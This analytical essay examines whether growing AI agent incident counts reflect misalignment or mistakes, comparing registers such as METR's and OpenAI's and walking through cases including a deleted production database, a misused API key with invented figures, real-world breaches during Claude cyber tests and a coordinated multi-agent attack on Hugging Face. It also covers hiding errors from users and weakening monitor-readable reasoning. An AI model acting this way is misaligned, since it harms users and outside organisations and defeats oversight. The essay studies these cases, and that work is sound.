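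The growth doesn't seem to have lasted. The Observatory's later figures show 306 incidents for July 2026, or 9.9 a day, compared with 10.0 a day at the end of the paper's period. Growth of 47% a month would have taken July's total to nearly 2,000. If the search and scoring stayed the same, the plateau is hard to reconcile with the idea that reports simply follow capability, because models kept improving in those months. Reports may have leveled off because people got used to agents deleting things and stopped posting about it.

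Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that estimating a model's propensity to scheme would require knowing the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but didn't. Posts on X can't provide that number. Collecting evidence from real use also doesn't entirely remove the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. In several of the transcripts, Gemini treated a real conversation as a test in its reasoning and adjusted to it.

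### METR's list of knowing overreach

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far beyond its intended scope the agent "knowingly went", so the overreach score depends on what the agent knew. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A grader built on Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks incidents within each tier.

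Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, so the list is good evidence that the knowing-harm rate, a, is above zero for several models doing ordinary tasks.

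Readers can't use METR's list to work out what share of harms are misalignment, because METR excludes mistakes before scoring begins. The list would look the same however many mistakes agents made last year.

The list also cannot show a trend. METR took 18 incidents from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating. Companies supplied two anonymously, and 24 came from public documents, including 13 from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, seven from the card for Opus 4.7 and one from the card for Opus 4.6. The number from public documents depends on which developers publish incidents and how many they describe in enough detail, so the differences between the three cards are not evidence of a steep rise in misbehaviour.

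### Reports labelled by behaviour

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* accepts complaints of almost any kind. By July 2026 the site had 3,607 user reports, collected from GitHub issues, Hacker News and LessWrong. It also collects posts from X but excludes them from the published figures. A language model assigns each report one or more labels. The site describes the collection as "Reports, not verified events".

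None of the labels depends on whether the model knew its behavior was unwanted. The most common are overeagerness (1,566 reports), "other misalignment" (1,555) and destructive actions (622). Overeagerness covers both an agent that believes the user wants the extra work and one that has read a rule against it and carried on. Sycophancy (328 reports) is again misalignment on the expansive reading, but often a mistake on the narrow one.

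The accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the collection as more than three thousand examples of reward hacking, but the site's classifier gave that label to only 217 of them. The essay uses the term for a family of behaviours, including overeagerness, and traces them to training that rewarded finishing a task more than respecting safeguards. If that explanation is right, most of these harms have an intrinsic reason and count as misalignment on the expansive reading, regardless of what the agent knew. The essay is cautious about motive. When a model claims to have done work it only appeared to do, the essay says the model lied, "but not necessarily maliciously".

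A record like this includes both mistakes and harms that models cause knowingly, so its total should fall if models do less harm because they are better informed. The total could still rise if people use agents more. The site also publishes the share of reports at each severity level by month, which growth in use alone need not change. Over the whole collection, 40.7% of the reports describe negligible harm and 3.4% describe severe harm.

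### Intent in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker comes closer to recording what the AI knew, because it classifies incidents by intent. It uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on the news. Each incident gets three causal ratings: what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and at what stage of the AI's life cycle it arose.

An incident can therefore be rated "intentional" even if the AI knew nothing about the harm. For example, a criminal who clones a voice to defraud someone causes harm intentionally, which DeepMind would call misuse. Finding misalignment in the tracker requires combining two ratings to select incidents that an AI, not a person, caused intentionally. Even then, the search would miss harms that the AI foresaw but didn't intend.

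MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study of how well language models classify incidents. Two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents, then agreed on final answers, which the researchers compared with those of eight models. On the causal ratings, every model matched the final answers clearly more often than the reviewers had first matched each other. Severity was harder to rate even for the reviewers, whose agreement on it was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Opus 4.6 gave the most consistent answers when asked again, but the tracker was still using Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the study.

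The comparison with people makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Suppose two reviewers each pick the right category 80% of the time and err independently. They will agree with each other in at most 68% of cases, so a model that is also right 80% of the time would appear to beat the human standard. The same applies to the Observatory's comparison of 0.77 with 0.70.

A larger problem is that the reviewers and the models had only the same news reports to work from. If an article says that an agent "ignored" an instruction, both may classify the act as intentional, even though the journalist never saw the agent's logs. High agreement shows that they interpreted the article the same way.

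Automatic labels can also blur the distinction between mistakes and misalignment. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), on reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and databases. Its AI-generated explanation attributes the harm to "malfunction and misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". On the narrow reading of misalignment, which depends on what the model knew, a model that misinterprets its permissions has made a mistake. A search for "misalignment" would therefore return an incident that may have been a mistake.

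### What OpenAI discloses

Developers can see far more than journalists or users, and OpenAI has begun regularly publishing some of what it sees. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September 2026, came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline.

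OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The definition doesn't mention what the model knows. OpenAI warns that the six reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

The number of incidents OpenAI reports would be a poor measure of how often its models misbehave. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions. A familiar kind of misbehaviour could therefore become ten times as common without producing ten times as many reports. OpenAI also described its earlier disclosures as ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, so the number of reports may rise simply because the company has started to report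 more regularly.

### A rate with a denominator

One of the six reports includes a rate. When a task involves more text than a model can work with at once, the model writes a summary so that a new instance can continue. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some summaries contained instructions for the next instance to conceal errors from the user. OpenAI detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from Sol's training and in 0.27% of those from the training of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*.

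These figures come from training rather than deployment, but they have two advantages over a count of complaints. OpenAI, at least, knows the total number of summaries, so heavier use can't raise the rate by itself. An instruction to hide an error is also fairly direct evidence that the model had noticed the error and expected someone to care.

The rate fell to an eighth of its earlier level. How much of that fall reflects a better disposition depends first on the detector. A fair comparison needs the same detector, with the same settings, for both models, and it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI used one. The detector could explain the whole fall only if it were much worse on Astra, for example if it caught 80% of the cases in Sol's summaries but only 10% of those in Astra's.

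The fall could also have several smaller causes. The denominator is all monitored summaries, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. If Astra made half as many errors worth hiding, hid them half as often, and wrote in a way that made the detector catch concealments half as often, the rate would fall by a factor of eight. Only the change in how often Astra hid its errors would be an improvement in disposition.

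Growing awareness should raise the rate if nothing else changes, because a model that notices more of its own errors has more errors it could hide. The rate fell, so something else must have outweighed any such effect.

An instance can also conceal an error by leaving it out of the summary it passes to the next instance, which then reports success because it has no record of the error. This false report is a mistake if "the AI system" means only the reporting instance, but concealment of a known error if it means the whole run. A detector that looks for instructions to conceal would miss the case under either definition.

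OpenAI has published two other rates for coding work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in 0.251% of real tasks from OpenAI employees, or about one in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI attributed this behaviour partly to overeagerness and partly to reading instructions too permissively. The rate is based on the user's likely reaction rather than on what the model knew, so it probably mixes mistakes with knowing harms.

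The other rate comes from a simulation OpenAI ran with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as Sol. If both models had the same tasks and permissions, neither wider use nor greater autonomy can explain the difference. But OpenAI's system card lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests, and a model may recognise that a task is simulated.

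Sol may also be an unusually bad starting point. When METR (2026) tested it in June, discarding the attempts in which it cheated left no data for several long tasks. An improvement on such a model is welcome, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Evidence in the models' own words

To classify an incident as a mistake or as misalignment based on what the system knew, people need evidence of that knowledge. Older systems left almost none. OpenAI's racing boat produced steering movements, and early chatbots produced only their answers. Many current agents write out their reasoning before they act, and users can post that reasoning online.

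In one of the Observatory's incidents, OpenAI's Codex was running in a mode that allowed it to read files but not change them. In its reasoning, it acknowledged this limit, but it then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. Without access to that reasoning, a cautious classifier might have attributed the incident to a confused agent or a faulty setting and scored it as an error.

The count of knowing harms can rise because models write down more of their reasoning. Suppose two generations of models each knowingly cause 100 harms, and the classifier counts a harm as knowing only if the written reasoning shows that the model knew. If 20% of the first generation's harms and 60% of the second's have such reasoning, the count triples from 20 to 60 because c has risen, with no change in awareness or disposition.

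The count can also fall because a model's written reasoning reveals less of what it knows, and this may have begun to happen with Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by this trend, because the company's strategy against misalignment depends on reading that reasoning and has no good substitute. If the second generation in the example showed its knowledge in only 10% of cases, the count would fall to 10 with no improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* similarly notes that training against scheming might remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better, two outcomes that look the same from outside.

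The decline isn't uniform. Transformer also reports that Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being evaluated. A model can therefore write more about its tests while its reasoning reveals less about misconduct, and a single measure of how "readable" a model is would not show the difference.

Written reasoning can also mislead. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect the process behind an action, so an alarming sentence may not show real scheming. Claude's users see another model's summary of its reasoning, so the screenshots are second-hand evidence. In many incidents, the user confronts the agent and it admits to having broken a rule. As with o3's answers to METR's questions, the admission doesn't show what the model knew when it acted.

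### Which explanations survive

The records differ in almost everything that affects a comparison:

| Record | Who reports | Who classifies | Is knowledge coded? | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Users of X | Claude Opus 4.6 | Indirectly, by excluding likely errors | None; compared with volume of posts |
| METR | METR and developers | METR and Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | None |
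| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Users of online forums | A language model | No | None |
| MIT | Mostly journalists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Intent, of people or AI | None |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Employees | Safety and alignment teams | No | None |
| OpenAI's summary rates | OpenAI's monitoring | A detector | In effect | Monitored summaries |

A rising count has at least six possible explanations: more use, more autonomy, more reporting, better detection, more awareness and a worse disposition. Their effects multiply, so if people used agents 2.5 times as much, each session offered 1.4 times as many opportunities for harm, and users were 1.4 times as likely to post about an incident, the count would rise 4.9 times. That would account for the Observatory's whole increase without any change in the models' awareness or disposition.

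Ruling out increased use as an explanation requires dividing incidents by a suitable measure of use, and in this group only OpenAI's rates do that. Greater autonomy is harder to rule out, because an agent with permission to delete files has opportunities to cause incidents that a chatbot lacks, even if both handle the same number of requests. Dividing by tasks or users does not correct for this difference. OpenAI's simulation would, provided that both models had the same permissions.

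The Observatory's comparison with other posts makes it unlikely that general talk about scheming caused the whole rise, but it can't rule out that people became more willing to share good transcripts. OpenAI's rates don't depend on whether users complain, but its published incident reports depend on what the company chooses to disclose, so an increase in their number could simply reflect more disclosure.

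The Observatory handles changes in detection better because it scored posts from every month with the same model. An improved classifier therefore can't explain the growth within those five months, though more revealing reasoning in the transcripts could. MIT plans to reclassify its whole database with a newer model, which would make the classifications of old and new incidents comparable. Developers' own monitoring has changed much more. AiNews reports that an OpenAI monitor based on GPT-5.4 found every incident that employees had reported involving the company's coding agents, as well as others they had missed. Any count that includes such discoveries would have risen when the monitor was switched on.

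None of the records measures k, so none can rule out a contribution from growing awareness. The Observatory's figures make it unlikely that awareness explains the whole rise, and the summary rates show that its effect didn't outweigh other changes between Sol and Astra. METR's list and the MIT tracker, as they stand, can't separate the effect of awareness from changes in reporting.

These records can neither establish nor rule out the most alarming explanation, that models have a worse disposition. A worse disposition would raise the Observatory's count, but so would the other explanations on the list. Determining whether the drop from 2.15% to 0.27% reflects a better disposition would require knowing how many errors each model noticed, what share of those it tried to hide, and what share of those attempts the detector caught.

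## Incident reports that show what the model knew

Most incident records don't show what the AI system knew when it acted, but a few incidents have produced enough material to attempt an answer. The five below came to light between July 2025 and September 2026. They aren't a representative sample, because the public heard of them only when a user complained or a developer chose to publish. But they allow the knowledge-based line to be tried on real cases. In one of them, the models knew less about the harm they were doing because they believed they were in a test.

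The best evidence of what a model knew is reasoning it wrote before it acted. For example, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, one instance left its successor the instruction "Be transparent only if asked". An instance that writes this expects the user to object to something. Such reasoning can mislead, but it at least predates the outcome.

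A model's behaviour is good evidence that it knew something if the behaviour would make no sense otherwise. For example, someone who goes looking for another person's key knows that he has none of his own. The evidence is much weaker when we know only that a fact was in the model's context, such as a rule in the prompt, because models often fail to use what they have read.

A model's own later account is the weakest evidence of what it knew when it acted. By the time a user asks why it deleted a file, the transcript already shows the damage and usually includes an angry message. The model can construct an explanation from that text, as any reader could, and the explanation may have little to do with why it deleted the file. Training that rewards agreeable answers may also make the model more likely to confess when the question assumes guilt.

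### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent could not change anything without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped his production database, which held the live data. By the agent's count, he lost records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

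Nearly everything the public knows about the agent's side of the incident comes from screenshots Lemkin posted on X of his conversation with it afterwards. The agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and had "panicked" when it saw what looked like an empty database. It rated the damage at 95 out of 100. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but a rollback brought it back.

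This reads like a confession to knowing harm, but only one of the agent's two claims supports that. If it remembered the freeze, it knew that its user didn't want it to act, but if it really thought the database was empty, it didn't know that there was anything to destroy. The narrow reading requires both kinds of knowledge, so if the agent's whole story is true, the deletion was a mistake made during a knowing breach of the rules. One could believe only the claim about the freeze, but both claims come from the same after-the-fact account, and the false statement about the rollback shows that the account was unreliable.

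Even an overseer with the same knowledge would have approved the chemist AI's mistaken compound. This suggests a rough test for the expansive reading, though the DeepMind paper doesn't propose it. If an overseer with the same information would have objected, missing information wasn't the problem, and the cause probably lies in the model or its training. An overseer who had read Lemkin's instructions would have stopped the command whatever the database seemed to contain, so the deletion is misalignment on the expansive reading.

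An agent that had lost track of the freeze would probably have run the same command, so whatever awareness this one had did not protect the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones. In DeepMind's scheme, that is a remedy for mistakes, because it keeps the system out of high-stakes situations. It would have saved Lemkin's records whether the deletion was a mistake or misalignment.

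### Someone else's key and invented figures

In one of the six cases that OpenAI published with its disclosure framework in September 2026, a user asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes how the model searched for exposed API keys, the codes that let a program use an online service, to get the figures. It found one in a public code repository, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*, and used it without authorisation. It still didn't get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for.

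The two acts should be judged separately, and the invented figures are the easier case. None of these accounts quotes the model's reasoning, so we have to infer what it knew from its behaviour, but the inference is strong. The model had tried and failed to fetch the figures, and then misstated where the figures in its answer came from. Unless the failed attempt had dropped out of its context by then, it had what it needed to know that its answer was false. A chatbot answering from memory, by contrast, may sincerely mistake a wrong number for a right one. It would also be odd for a model at this level not to know that its developer objects to made-up data. Inventing the figures was therefore misalignment on both readings.

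The use of the key is harder to classify. The search shows that the model knew it was using somebody else's key, but not that it expected anybody to mind. Some public data services give keys to nearly anyone who asks. Fortune (2026) reports on OpenAI agents that used other people's keys to query American crime statistics, and quotes the remark that "almost anyone could acquire these API keys". A model might assume it could use such a key without asking. The narrow reading doesn't settle the question, but the expansive reading does, because an overseer who watched the search would have refused permission.

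Yeni Şafak reports that all six cases arose in training and evaluation, so the question may not have come from a person who needed the answer, and the incident may have misled nobody. In that case, "misalignment" describes what the model would have done to a real user.

A less aware model would probably have given the user false figures too. Chatbots of a few years ago regularly invented statistics and sources for them, and on the narrow reading most of those were mistakes, because the model had looked nothing up and probably didn't know it should. Of the five incidents, the one with the county figures comes closest to a mistake that has simply turned into misalignment. The user would see the same kind of answer from both models, and the difference would appear only in the log. The use of the key has no such counterpart, because a model that didn't know what an API key was for wouldn't have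 gone looking for one.

### Files that were meant to stay local

In another of OpenAI's cases, agents working together on a training task couldn't open one another's files, so they uploaded them to public file-hosting websites. This left finished work at public web addresses. IT-Online reports that the task had asked the agents to use only local files.

The agents must have known where the files were, since they were using the sites to exchange them. Neither IT-Online nor Forlini quotes any reasoning in which an agent considers the instruction at that moment or expects an outsider to find the files. The instruction "Use only local files" can also mean either that agents shouldn't bring material in from outside or that they shouldn't let material out. An agent that understood it in the first sense broke no rule it knew of.

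On the narrow reading, this counts as a mistake by default, because the public evidence doesn't show that the agents knew. The full logs might contain reasoning that shows they did, which would make it misalignment.

The expansive reading points to misalignment. The agents knew the files were inaccessible because they had run into the problem themselves, which weakens the objection that this fault in the environment was an extrinsic reason. An overseer who saw the same instruction and failed attempts would have told them to report the problem. Instead, the agents worked around it, probably because training had rewarded finished tasks.

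A similar case among the six has better evidence that the model acted on purpose. An unreleased model had to list lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres and found the right answer with a short program. Its instructions also asked for a browser citation, which it didn't have, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without asking the user. The upload was useful only as something to cite, so the model must have known that the answer didn't come from the citation. The answer was correct, though, and it's hard to say whom the citation harmed. Forlini reports that this has happened several times, first in October 2025.

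How a less aware agent would have handled the shared files depends on what it didn't know. If it didn't know that public hosting sites existed, it would have got stuck and handed in incomplete work. If it knew about the sites but not who could see files posted there, it would still have uploaded everything, and the exposure would have been a plain mistake.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

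Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 is the most useful of the five for testing the migration argument, because it describes what three models did as they came across evidence that they were harming real organisations. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cyber tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

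In each run, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

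All three models at first mistook the real targets for part of the exercise. Their actions diverged as signs accumulated that the targets were real.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, though in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real never led it to stop.

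Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. Early in the run, the model wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the systems' calendar showed 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. It never reconsidered this, even when strangers' machines began to install the software.

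The third and newest model, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it noticed that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack unprompted.

The evidence here is reasoning written at the time, though Anthropic selected and described most of it. The company said it would release one transcript and was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts.

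What the internal model did counts as a mistake on both the narrow and expansive readings. It didn't know about a fault in the test setup, and an overseer who had read the same prompt would have let it begin. The harm Mythos 5 did is also a mistake on the narrow reading, because the model had the right rule but the wrong facts. On the expansive reading, that harm is misalignment. Mythos 5 dismissed evidence that the internet was real because it had a false belief about what year it could be. An examiner could find that flaw by studying the model, without checking any network settings. Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

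Opus 4.7 is harder to classify, partly because Anthropic describes its behaviour in two ways. In its account of the four runs, Anthropic attributes the idea that the real company was part of the exercise to only two. In its general lessons, Anthropic says that models which recognised a system as real and carried on did so because they assumed this was part of the challenge. On the narrow reading, if Opus 4.7 sincerely assumed this in all four runs, it was wrong about what Anthropic wanted and made a mistake. If it simply carried on in two of them, those two are misalignment. On the expansive reading, all four are misalignment either way, because an overseer who realised that the company was real would have called off the attack.

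Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), in another AI-generated explanation, attributes them to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. That describes the internal model's behaviour fairly but fits Opus 4.7 badly, because the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had recognised that the system was real.

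### When belief in a test makes harm unknowing

In Anthropic's incidents, the models' belief that they were being tested counts against the migration argument. Models that could state exactly why the act would be wrong did it anyway because they thought no real person was involved.

The prompt had told the models they were in a test, and they were, but they wrongly believed that everything they could reach was part of it. Anthropic adds that such exercises commonly contain realistic details, so those details aren't clear evidence that a target is real. Only Mythos 5 defended the belief against evidence it had noticed. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a mistaken belief about a test can cause real harm, but weaker evidence that models will form such beliefs on their own. That is plausible, though, given the transcripts on X in which Gemini treated a real conversation as a test.

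Believing it was in a hacking exercise also made the model behave worse. The task in such an exercise is to attack, so a model that thinks it is in one has no reason to hold back.

The earlier invented example shows how this could distort the figures. The better-informed model understood 9,000 of its 10,000 opportunities for harm and caused 180 knowing harms and 100 unknowing ones. Suppose it now mistakes a tenth of those 9,000 for simulations and takes the harmful action in half of them because it believes nothing is at stake. Knowing harms fall from 180 to 162, because the model now understands only 8,100 opportunities. Unknowing harms rise from 100 to 550. Total harm is about two and a half times as high, while the misaligned share drops from 64% to 23%. A developer who tracked only the number of misaligned incidents would see a slight improvement.

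The awareness share, k, can therefore fall as models learn more about testing in general. It rises only if they also learn to recognise where a test ends, and there are some signs that they do. The internal model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop, which Anthropic calls consistent with more advanced models responding better. Anthropic also warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The three models faced different scenarios, and the internal model may have stopped because it saw plainer evidence than Mythos 5 did.

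If Opus 4.7 had been less aware, it would probably have done the same damage in all four runs without noticing that the company was real, and every run would have been a mistake. A less aware version of the internal model would have gone on for longer. Little would have changed for Mythos 5, because it questioned a belief that a less aware model would never have questioned, but then reasoned its way back to it.

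### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages for one another in an internal software repository, and began to cooperate. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were instances of what OpenAI calls an internal research prototype not intended for release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

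At first, outsiders had to infer what the agents knew from their actions. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and might not have considered its work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who had helped reconstruct the attack said the agent wasn't trying to break things and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The agents' own reasoning contradicts the claim about knowledge. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made that reasoning public on 26 August, after two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents knew they didn't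 have permission and said so while deciding what to do.

The early reports were right that the agents did not intend to harm Hugging Face, but neither reading of "know" requires such an intention. METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each. Of these, 97 appeared to want access to the program that would score their work, or information about it. 89 appeared to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 appeared to want to help other agents.

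METR notes that agents may have mistaken other agents' assignments on the message board for instructions, and one researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that sincerely believed the board could authorise an attack might have an excuse, because it would be wrong about what its developer wanted. But METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

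A few agents acted on their objections. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. A third suggested on the board that it email a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, then dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. An agent's knowledge of what was wrong could therefore affect its behaviour, but it seldom did. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

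If all 533 agents knew what they were doing, the knowing-harm rate in this situation was above 90%. That rate should not be applied to other work, because the agents copied and encouraged one another, so their choices were more like one decision that spread than 533 separate ones. METR also did not establish that all of them knew. It checked whether agents understood that their actions were unintended only in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts.

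METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worries that the resulting summaries are too charitable. That bias would make the agents look less aware than they were, so it doesn't weaken the case that they knew.

A false belief about a test also contributed to this incident. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. They didn't use it because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so most of the attackers were looking for a way to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Mythos 5 caused harm unknowingly because its false belief was about whether anyone real would suffer. The ExploitGym agents were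 wrong about what they could gain from the attack, but they knew that Hugging Face was a real company and that nobody had authorised them to attack it.

On the narrow reading, the attack is misalignment for every agent whose reasoning resembles the lines METR quotes, and probably for most of the others. It is also misalignment on the expansive reading, because OpenAI attributes the behaviour to reward hacking and to persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, both of which are traits of the models. In August, OpenAI again called the behaviour unintended, according to Fortune. That describes OpenAI's intentions, which are one half of DeepMind's definition, but not what the agents knew. OpenAI also concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop.

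A less aware model would probably have failed its impossible task without attacking anyone. To join the attack, an agent had to understand that something would score its work, that the details might be stored elsewhere, and that other agents had the same problem. So the attack, like exploiting a grader, adds to the count of misalignment without reducing the count of mistakes.

### How often the reading decides

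| Incident | Main evidence of knowledge | Narrow reading | Expansive reading | Probable result with a less aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Later self-report | Mistake, on weak evidence | Misalignment | The same deletion |
| OpenAI's invented figures | Inference from behaviour | Misalignment (use of the key undecided) | Misalignment | False figures as a mistake, no use of the key |
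| OpenAI's uploaded files | Inference from behaviour | Mistake by default | Misalignment | Unfinished work, or the same upload |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Reasoning written at the time | Mistake, except perhaps for Opus 4.7 | Misalignment, except for the internal model | The same attacks or longer ones |
| Hugging Face | Reasoning written at the time | Misalignment | Misalignment | A failed task and no attack |

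The narrow and expansive readings give different labels to three of the five incidents: the deleted database, the uploaded files and at least part of the Anthropic case. Better evidence might lead both readings to the same label for the first two, since reasoning written at the time could show that the agents knew after all. Such reasoning is already available for Mythos 5, but the label still depends on whether a sincere belief based on bad reasoning counts as ignorance. An incident register would list two of the five as misalignment on the narrow reading, or three if Opus 4.7 knowingly went beyond its task, and all five on the expansive reading.

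## How to compare incident figures between model generations

An incident register's totals can change because someone interprets "know" differently or because newer models know more. Doctors and statisticians have dealt with shifting categories for decades, and some of their methods would work for AI incidents.

### When categories changed in medicine and crime statistics

Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers phenomenon*, compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had better six-month survival in each of the three main stages of the disease. But new scans had revealed small metastases that earlier doctors would have missed, so some patients who would once have counted as early-stage now counted as late-stage. These patients did worse than the rest of the early group and better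 than the rest of the late group. Moving them to the late group raised the survival rates of both groups, though nobody lived longer. When the researchers sorted patients by symptoms, which a scan can't alter, the two cohorts had similar survival rates.

The name comes from a joke by the humorist Will Rogers. In the version given in *Will Rogers revisited*, people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average IQ of both places.

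Causes of death changed category in 1999, when the United States adopted the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996 and compared their classification under both revisions. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

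Comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia, and it includes septic shock |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Coders no longer require a definitive diagnosis |

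When statisticians classified the same deaths under ICD-10 instead of ICD-9, Alzheimer's disease entered the ten leading causes of death in eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out. To compare years on either side of the change, they multiply the older count for each cause by its comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives the example of septicaemia, where the state's 317 deaths in 1998 are multiplied by 1.19 to give about 377.

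A new definition can reverse a trend. Until 2013 the FBI's main crime statistics counted only forcible rape of women. The new definition drops the requirement of force and includes male victims and more kinds of assault. Chokshi (2014) reported that the number of rapes rose from 13,242 in the first half of 2012 to 14,400 in the first half of 2013, but fell by 10.6% under the old definition. National estimates rose from 85,141 for all of 2012 to more than 113,000 for all of 2013, according to VICE's *One violent crime in the US keeps trending up while others drop* (2019).

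For the FBI's *Rape addendum*, statisticians applied the old and new definitions of rape to the same 2013 records and counted 26,994 offences under the old definition and 38,250 under the new one, 41.7% more. The FBI published figures under both definitions and warned readers not to assume that a rise meant more violence.

### Where the parallels fail

In all three cases, the rule or the instrument changed while the thing being classified stayed the same. With AI incidents, the models change, but the knowledge-based line between mistakes and misalignment can stay the same. A coder who rereads a 1996 death certificate under ICD-10 may classify it differently, but a coder who rereads a 2023 incident should reach the original classification, because the 2023 model lacked the relevant knowledge.

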